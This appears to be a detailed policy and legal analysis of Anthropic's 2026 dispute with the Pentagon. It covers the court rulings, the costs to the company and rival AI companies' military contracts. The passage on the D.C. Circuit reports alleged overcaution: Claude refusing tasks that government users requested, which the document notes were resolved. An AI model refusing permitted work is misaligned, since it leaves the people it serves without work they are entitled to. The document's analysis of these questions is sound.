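Anthropic had a separate reason for each exception. For the weapons exception, it argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without human oversight, and that a mistake could be grave. In an email to Michael in January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and weren't meant to second-guess the military's expertise. The Pentagon tests each model before deployment, but Anthropic has seen how its models fail across many more kinds of use.

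The government can obtain location records, browsing histories and data on people's social connections, most of which reveal little separately. AI can combine them into a detailed picture of any American's life, and can do so for millions of people. Anthropic's main argument on surveillance was that existing law wasn't written with that ability in mind, so a promise to stay within the law offers less protection than it appears to. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

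Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, supports part of this. She writes that the law leaves significant gaps on domestic AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. For instance, only an internal directive requires the Pentagon to rigorously test lethal autonomous systems before deployment. The department could revise that directive without new legislation, although Rosen notes that such revisions are usually slow.

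The Pentagon said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions. If that was true, it would have used Claude in much the same way with or without the exceptions. The remaining dispute was over who decides and, as Nolan suggested, over what counts as "autonomous" or "surveillance".

But a private contract is a weak way to govern military AI. It binds only the companies that sign it, and the public has no vote on its terms. Rosen criticizes both sides for this and adds that neither Anthropic's terms nor those OpenAI later agreed to with the Pentagon prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners.

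### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company can challenge a FASCSA exclusion by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of receiving notice. Anthropic challenged the two directives and the section 3252 designation in California, where the case went to Lin.

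On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction restoring the situation that existed before the directives. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and granted permanent relief.

Lin decided that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in section 3252. The law is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, and openly insisting on a contract term isn't sabotage. Hegseth also didn't give Congress the discussion of milder measures that the law requires. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

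Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before imposing the penalties, and its First Amendment rights by retaliating against its public criticism. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memo that the company's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

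The government's main defence on free speech was that it would have imposed the same penalty if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for two years without any documented security concern, and the private talks had stayed respectful. In her view, the record suggested that officials would have quietly signed a deal after punishing Anthropic in public.

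Hegseth's ultimatum, however, suggests that Anthropic's refusal brought on the penalty, not its criticism. He threatened to designate Anthropic if it rejected the term, and Heck's account doesn't mention any demand for silence. But the press had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, so the timing fits either explanation. The cause matters to the ethics tax argument because a quieter company might have lost only the contract if the criticism brought on the penalty, but silence wouldn't have helped if the refusal did.

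### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals court was less sympathetic. On 8 April it declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during the US war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

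On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as FASCSA uses the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority looked to the effect on the product and did not require a bad motive, so the term could apply even if the supplier's aim was safety.

The majority cited evidence that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing things government users asked for, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. The majority also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the department unsure what the model would do. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

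The evidence of past refusals looks thin. The case documented in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency that was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited. But the majority was concerned with what might happen in future, and judges usually defer heavily to the government's predictions about national security.

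The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It concluded that the department had satisfied due process by promptly giving Anthropic notice, reasons for the decision and a chance to contest it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote FASCSA to protect government systems against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that a US company openly building safety limits into its product is a different matter. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

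### Why both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different government orders, so neither cancels the other. Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and blocked the two directives, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation. A court could also accept both readings of the law without contradiction, because FASCSA covers "any person", including a domestic company, while section 3252 requires "an adversary", and a domestic company doesn't become one by openly refusing a contract term.

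The courts' conclusions about the Constitution are harder to reconcile. The same officials made both designations in the same week, after the same negotiations. Lin concluded that they were punishing speech, while Katsas concluded that they were responding to a refusal. Both findings can stand legally because each applies only to the order before that court, but they give incompatible accounts of why the government acted.

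The courts also treated the lack of advance notice differently. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The judges in that case refused to presume that a chance to respond beforehand would have made no difference. According to Anthropic's later petition, the panel in its case decided that a chance to respond would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

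### What a refusal can now cost

Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to take its business elsewhere, so a company that refuses its terms risks little more than an ordinary commercial loss. The department was already moving to other AI providers, and Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reported. But in Lin's view, officials cannot turn other customers against a supplier because it criticised them.

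The D.C. Circuit's ruling raises the commercial cost of refusing a contract term, because the supplier also loses business from companies that use its product in their Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. The designation doesn't extend to contractors' civilian work, so the remaining penalty is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced in February.

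The ruling could also affect other developers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes it as potentially extending FASCSA to domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. Leading AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests, which may count as manipulation on the majority's reading. A defense secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both points. A company negotiating with the Pentagon now has to consider the risk of designation, even if the department never mentions it.

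### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argued that Hegseth bypassed the law's notice procedure, that the decision conflicts with the court's earlier due process rulings, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

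A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). On 18 November the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with lawyers' advice to government contractors, which treated the decision as important well beyond Anthropic.

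On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not yet announced a decision. The FASCSA designation stays in force unless a court or the Pentagon changes it. If the full court turns Anthropic down, the company can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

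## What the refusal cost Anthropic and what it gained

Most of the figures for Anthropic's losses come from Anthropic, which wanted them to look large in court and small to its customers. Its share prospectus, published in October 2026, is a more reliable record of how the business did after February, but no document shows how it would have done without the dispute.

### Government sales

The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or up to $100 million a year on average. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. A year of the contract was therefore worth about 2 percent of 2025 revenue, and in the first half of 2026 the company took in $200 million about every two days. These comparisons overstate the direct loss, because the $200 million was a ceiling and seven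 months of the agreement had already passed when Anthropic refused the new terms.

The contract was also a way into a larger market. According to the March injunction order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), Anthropic had expected annual recurring revenue of "several hundred million dollars" from the public sector in 2026. Its recurring revenue from the sector had quadrupled between December and the end of January, and the company projected that it would reach billions within five years. If the 2026 figure was $500 million, it would equal about 1.5 percent of the $33.2 billion Anthropic earned from all customers in the first nine months of the year. Losing every government customer would therefore have hurt Anthropic little in 2026. The potential loss over five years is larger, but the projection relies heavily on two months of unusually fast growth.

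Several government customers left within days. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced they were ending all use of Claude, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Anthropic it was shutting Claude down. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, removed Claude from its AI platform, so Anthropic lost a sales channel as well as a customer.

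Some of these losses may be temporary. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, one of the company's newer models, "in an array of sensitive contexts". But the Pentagon had kept moving its own work to other suppliers.

### What Anthropic told the court

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated the wider damage in a sworn declaration filed with the lawsuit in March. The Times of India quotes the declaration in *Anthropic takes US government to court*. Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue was at risk if customers thought the government's measures barred Claude only from Pentagon work. If they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts, defence contractors and other companies dependent on the Pentagon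 might cut their spending by 50 to 100 percent. After allowing for how likely each customer was to take the broader view, Rao concluded that Anthropic could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

This is consistent with Amodei's earlier assurance that most customers were unaffected. He was describing what the designation legally covered, while Rao's larger estimate included customers who feared it covered more.

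There was some evidence of that fear. Anthropic told the court that within days, deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled, prospective clients had pulled out of negotiations and that some customers had terminated contracts. These are again the company's own claims, though made under oath, and a stalled deal may still close.

| Possible loss | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million over two years | Contract ceiling |
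| All government sales | Several hundred million dollars a year | Anthropic's projection for 2026 |
| Deals delayed in the first days | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Anthropic's sworn statement |
| Sales at risk if customers drop Claude only for Pentagon work | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 | Rao's estimate |
| Sales at risk if some customers leave altogether | Billions of dollars in 2026 | Rao's estimate |

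These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some sales twice.

Rao's figure of billions assumed that all the government's measures would stay in force. Judge Lin blocked most of them after four weeks, so that estimate was never tested. The designation that survived in the D.C. Circuit covers only Pentagon work, which is close to Rao's narrow scenario. He estimated that this scenario would put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk in 2026, more than the original contract was worth in a year.

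### Investors and the stock market listing

Rao also worried about investors. One major investor had told him that the Pentagon was contacting the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from outside and couldn't yet pay for its computing power out of sales. If investors lost confidence, he argued, the company couldn't train competitive models, and it would then lose customers and deter more investors.

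That spiral didn't happen. On 18 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its projected range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms that this was a record. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts the company's value at the offer price at around $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares. That is about four times investors' February valuation of $380 billion.

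Some headlines gave a figure of $2 trillion because the shares opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 the next day. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows.

The buyers knew that an appeals court had upheld the designation in September. They may still have expected it to cost Anthropic billions, since a few billion dollars is a tiny fraction of a $1.5 trillion valuation.

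Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Companies list nearly everything that could go wrong in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't measure any harm. But customers who stay on tougher terms would still hurt Anthropic in a way that wouldn't show up as lost revenue.

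The prospectus also shows a loss before tax of about $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which has almost nothing to do with the Pentagon. Most of it is an accounting charge, taken because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible notes worth more. The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million.

### The June export restrictions

In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, said in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. He said customers who had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble. Most of Anthropic's revenue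 comes from customers who pay by use, so it loses revenue as soon as a model is switched off, unless those customers move to another version of Claude.

Hegseth doesn't run the Commerce Department, and his satisfaction doesn't explain why it acted. He did encourage people to see its action as another penalty for the refusal. "Every passing day proves why that was the right move," he posted that weekend about having expelled Anthropic from the Pentagon, as Fortune (2026) reported.

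The restrictions Karstens described depended on users' nationality, which has no obvious connection with Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune that companies should expect government intervention when they build something "powerful enough to scare people". The article raised the possibility that OpenAI might hold back its next model for fear of a similar order. If Linthicum is right, the cost came from building a very capable model and would not be part of the ethics tax, since a company that had accepted all the Pentagon's terms could face it too.

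On this evidence, the Commerce restrictions shouldn't be counted as pressure on Anthropic's safety positions. They would count if Commerce had given the company's usage limits as its reason, or if officials had spared an equally capable model from a more cooperative company, but Hegseth's remarks establish neither. The order does show that Anthropic faced hostile officials and heavy regulatory risk in the same month.

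### New customers, staff and supporters

Anthropic's clearest early gain was Claude's rise to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. A million extra subscribers paying $20 a month, for example, would bring in $240 million a year, more than twice what the Pentagon contract could have. But the chart ranks apps by downloads, and many people who download a free app never pay for it or soon stop using it.

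Most of Anthropic's money comes from elsewhere. In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in revenue, up from about 950 a year earlier. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each, or eight times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. If one of them left over the dispute, or stayed because of it, that could affect revenue more than the surge in downloads.

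There is less evidence on ordinary businesses. 7wData reports that in a May survey by Ramp, an expense-management company, 34.4 percent of businesses were paying Anthropic and 32.3 percent were paying OpenAI. That is a good result for a company the government had called a security risk in March. But one month's figures can't show whether the refusal won those customers, and Ramp's survey may not represent businesses in general.

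Anthropic's staff also grew quickly. The Information put it at around 3,000 in May, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, and the commentator TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives about 5,300 at the end of September. But a company growing this fast would have hired thousands of people without the refusal. A better test of whether the refusal helped would be whether candidates with offers from several AI companies became more likely to choose Anthropic after February, and whether fewer of its employees left.

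Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and retired military leaders filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). So did 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about AI risks. The journalist Barbara Booth reported that a technology trade group also wrote to Hegseth in protest.

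Much of this support was for limits on the government's power rather than limits on military AI. Trade associations of government contractors told the court that their members feared being treated the same way, without any findings or process. A contractor could have that fear and still be willing to sell the Pentagon whatever it asked for. Microsoft (2026), which backed Anthropic's request for an emergency order on 10 March, also had a commercial interest, because it offers Claude through its cloud platform. Anthropic's prospectus lists $31 billion of planned spending on Microsoft's computing services. These briefs don't measure public opinion, though they probably reassured some nervous customers.

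### What OpenAI lost

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the department broke with Anthropic on 27 February. Any losses OpenAI suffered because of that agreement reduce Anthropic's ethics tax.

The nearly 300 percent jump in uninstalls that Nossel cites may have represented a small share of OpenAI's users. It means that people were deleting the app at about four times the usual rate. If 0.1 percent of users normally delete it on a given day, a number chosen only for illustration, the jump would raise that to 0.4 percent. Over a week, OpenAI would lose about 2 percent more of its users than usual, and some of them would come back. The departure of a prominent executive is harder to quantify and may have mattered more if other employees shared the objection.

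In an internal Anthropic memo that became public on 4 March, Amodei added to the criticism by dismissing the safety terms OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". He soon apologised for the memo's tone, which he said did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The apology suggests he saw a downside to attacking a rival and the government so openly, even while some consumers were rewarding him for it.

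OpenAI seems to have recovered. TheZvi judged that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter "relative to OpenAI and others", mainly because of differences in model quality. Any consumer backlash that OpenAI still faced by then wasn't enough to offset its better product. OpenAI also gained Pentagon work that Anthropic lost. The size of Anthropic's ethics tax remains unknown without figures for what that work earned and how much the departing users would have paid.

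### Why rapid growth settles little

Anthropic's revenue grew steeply after the refusal. One way to check whether the refusal contributed is to compare that growth with the trend before the dispute. In February Anthropic reported that its run rate, which projects a year's revenue from current sales, was $14 billion and had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. The table projects the run rate forward from the end of 2025 at tenfold growth a year. The actual figures for the end of 2025, May and July come from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which relied on an unnamed person for the July figure. The October figure is an estimate from the market data firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

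| Date | Actual run rate | Run rate at tenfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $11–13 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | $19–23 billion |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | $34 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $80 billion | $61 billion |

Anthropic was far ahead of its old trend by May, but it had already moved ahead in February, before the refusal. A more ordinary explanation for the growth is Claude Code, its tool for writing software. Claude Code's run rate rose from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* also names it as a key source of the company's growth. Businesses bought it because it was good at programming, and probably few of them had strong views on the Pentagon's contract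 terms.

The slowdown later in the year supports the same conclusion. Revenue rose 144 percent between the first and second quarters, then 47 percent in the third. TheZvi blamed disappointing versions of Claude, problems with how the Fable model retained customers' data, and a strong new model from OpenAI. Some observers also thought customers used AI less over the summer. Changes in the products can explain both the rapid growth in spring and the slower growth in summer more easily than the refusal can.

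Numbers this large could also obscure revenue lost because of the refusal. If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion. A loss of $1 billion would be 2 percent of that, and revenue rose by nearly $7 billion between the first and second quarters. A gain of the same size would be just as hard to see, so the growth is weak evidence that the refusal made Anthropic money or that it cost nothing.

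The refusal did not cost Anthropic enough to threaten the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the refusal. It lost $567 million in the third quarter, while revenue was still rising.

Timing helped Anthropic a great deal, because a loss of $2 billion would have been over 40 percent of its revenue in 2025. A smaller AI company facing the same penalty today might not survive long enough to win in court. Anthropic's experience is therefore a poor guide to what a refusal would cost a company that is growing slowly or sells mainly to governments.

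### Separating the dispute from everything else

The most useful comparison would set customers who hold Pentagon contracts against similar customers who don't. Both groups saw the same new models and the same news, but only the first had a contract to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending on Claude rose by 120 percent between January and June among defence contractors and by 150 percent among comparable companies. For every 100 they spent in January, the contractors would then be spending 220 instead of 250, so the penalty would have cost Anthropic 12 percent of its sales to them. Anthropic has the records to calculate this. Outsiders could try with payment data, although few large defence contractors are likely to appear in it.

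This method would miss the gains, because customers of both kinds may have admired the refusal. To measure those gains, researchers could check how many people who signed up in the week after 27 February were still paying six months later, and compare them with people who joined in an ordinary week. They would also need to subtract the users who would have joined anyway, perhaps using sign-ups for an AI app not involved in the dispute as a guide.

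Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, its share price can also be used to estimate what investors think the designation costs. The estimate will be the change in the price when the D.C. Circuit decides whether to rehear the case, minus that day's movement in similar companies. It will be very rough, because ordinary trading can easily move a share by more than 1 percent, and 1 percent of Anthropic was worth about $17 billion at the first day's closing price.

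## What rival companies agreed to on military use

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Google, OpenAI and xAI already held similar contracts. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had announced awards to all four companies in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review, and its refusal opened that classified work to the others.

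The Pentagon had at least one replacement ready before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. On the day Hegseth met Amodei, Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* reported that xAI had accepted an "all lawful use" clause. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said OpenAI and Google had agreed to one in principle.

### OpenAI's agreement

Altman announced OpenAI's deal on 27 February, hours after he publicly backed Anthropic for standing firm (Fortune, 2026). The next day, the company published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The document listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring of citizens.

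OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It also says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren points out in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked Hegseth how officials decide what is appropriate. If they decide that a weapon needs no human control, OpenAI's clause doesn't require any.

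OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing weapons, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" with no date. Government lawyers could argue that "Department policy" means the policy in force at the time.

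OpenAI also relies on technical controls. The military reaches its models through the cloud, and OpenAI doesn't install them on "edge" devices, such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the software that monitors and filters what the models do, and has security-cleared staff working with the department. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its connection, but less so for weapons that stay connected, because a model in a data centre could still choose their targets. OpenAI's filters would have to catch that, and because the network is classified, outsiders can't check whether they do.

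These controls are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might change or disable Claude during an operation, although Anthropic had no access to models the Pentagon had already deployed. OpenAI says it can update its filters while the military is using its models. If so, the Pentagon let OpenAI keep more control over deployed models than Anthropic ever had.

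### The surveillance clause and its critics

OpenAI's original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that this wording left out location records, browsing histories and financial data that the government can buy from data brokers. Anthropic had objected to the "all lawful purposes" term largely because of this kind of data.

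After a public backlash, Altman asked Michael to rework the clause. On 2 March OpenAI published new wording saying the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. Altman told employees that rushing out the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had not yet formally signed the change when Axios reported it.

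The critics then objected to the word "intentionally", which a former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) was a "get out of jail free card". An agency that monitors a foreigner can also collect the messages of Americans who write to that person, then say it never intended to watch the Americans. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow such incidental surveillance.

OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept he didn't believe the contract contained such a limit, because it would keep the tools away from analysts working on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he isn't neutral. But neither of the two new clauses OpenAI published mentions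 the NSA.

Some critics object more broadly to relying on existing law at all. Tech Policy Press argued that the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" implies that it considers domestic mass surveillance legal in some cases. OpenAI replied that the department had made clear it considers such surveillance illegal. TheZvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* points out that "domestic mass surveillance" has no standard meaning in American law. Officials could therefore sincerely call it illegal and still analyse Americans' data in bulk.

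In September The Intercept obtained a version of an OpenAI contract in which the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI called it an early draft and said it had rejected that language. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The documents therefore show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but not whether OpenAI agreed to supply one.

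### How the terms compare

The table compares Anthropic's final position with OpenAI's published terms and with Google's, which are known only from a press report.

| Issue | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
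| Autonomous weapons | None that attack with no human involved | None where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Other automated decisions | No exception sought | None where the same rules require human approval | None reported |
| Control after deployment | No access to the deployed model | OpenAI runs and updates the safety stack | Google adjusts filters at the government's request |

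OpenAI said its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement", including Anthropic's. It does have one more red line than Anthropic's and more technical controls. But Anthropic's weapons exception would have applied even to uses the law permitted, while OpenAI's follows the law and the department's policy.

OpenAI's amended surveillance clause looks stronger. It covers purchased data, and unlike Anthropic's exception it isn't limited to "mass" surveillance. If the Pentagon reads the clause as written, it accepted a restriction close to one it had refused Anthropic days earlier, and departed from its own January policy, which LexBlog summarises as allowing no usage constraints beyond those in statute.

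Whether Anthropic could have had the same deal is still disputed. OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, and Altman was still pressing for this in early March. A Pentagon official told Axios that the department was open to reasonable discussion and that Anthropic had refused because of "personal vendettas". But at about the same time, Michael was telling Amodei that the two sides were very close. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether any supplier had received terms he had not offered to Anthropic.

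Who decides how the military uses AI may have mattered more than which uses were forbidden. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) concluded from the emails between Amodei and Michael that the two men were fighting over whether an AI company can set any limits on military use. OpenAI avoided much of that fight by tying its limits to existing government rules.

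### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

The reported terms of Google's deal come from an unnamed person who spoke to The Information in April. TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) repeats the reported wording and notes that Reuters could not verify it. Google's public-sector division told The Information only that the new arrangement amended an existing contract.

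If the report is accurate, Google's limits are the weakest of the three sets. Its contract uses "should not", which is weaker than OpenAI's "shall not". The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes at the end of the sentence, so it might qualify the limits on both surveillance and weapons. The contract would then permit mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight and control. The contract also gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google must help change its safety settings when the government asks.

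xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed in February to supply its Grok models for classified work. It is the clearest case of a rival accepting the Pentagon's demand outright, although its contract may contain limits that neither side has disclosed.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group of companies to use their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Associated Press counted seven companies in *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, while DefenseScoop (2026) listed eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, the startup Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had announced earlier. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the money, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026).

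Not all of these suppliers faced the same choice Anthropic did. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle provide much of the computing power that other companies' models run on. Nvidia offers open models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify on its own, so Nvidia would struggle to enforce a usage limit. Reflection had not yet released a model.

Several of the companies said the military would not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. An unnamed person told the Associated Press that one agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for respect for constitutional rights (Newsmax, *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems*, 2026). The person didn't name the company.

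### Where Anthropic's work went

Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of Anthropic's classified work had moved to its competitors and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work already moved included everything on the Maven Smart System, a military data platform made by Palantir. Michael said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He had an incentive to call the replacement a success, and he gave no test results.

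OpenAI signed within hours, but moving the work took about seven months, and for most of that time the Pentagon kept using Claude in some of its classified systems. The refusal therefore changed what the department could use much more slowly than the announcements suggested. This delay matters for the argument that a refusal achieves nothing if a rival will step in.

It is also unclear how much of this work Anthropic would have kept if it had accepted the terms, and only that part counts toward the ethics tax. In September Michael called relying on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". In May, however, he had told CNBC that the department sought several suppliers after learning that its one partner didn't want to work with it in the way the department wanted. On either account, Anthropic would probably have had to share classified work eventually.

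The rivals' advantage was also smaller outside defence. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that on 27 October Anthropic announced a government-wide purchasing agreement that gives agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude. Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local organisations use its models.

The companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms avoided the lost direct sales and the designation that Anthropic faced. OpenAI lost some users, drew public criticism, and had to renegotiate within days. There is little sign that Google or xAI faced comparable consequences.

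### Military limits since 2018

The limits at issue in 2026 were much narrower than those AI companies had once set themselves. Google was the earliest major example. In 2017 it began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When the work became public in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

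Here the pressure came from staff, who favoured caution. The contract was small, but leaked emails showed that Google had expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year, so by leaving it gave up substantial expected revenue. Google stayed in the defence market, and Pichai said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Palantir later took over much of Maven, whose successor ran on Claude until this year.

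OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company replaced that ban with a general rule against harming people or developing weapons. It said it wanted clearer principles and pointed to national security work it considered beneficial, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. The change also opened a new market to OpenAI, which was working with the defence company Anduril on countering drones by the end of the year and won its Pentagon contract in 2025. That sequence suggests a commercial motive, but it does not suggest that rivals forced the change, because a company can drop a restriction to win new business even if it has lost no customers to competitors.

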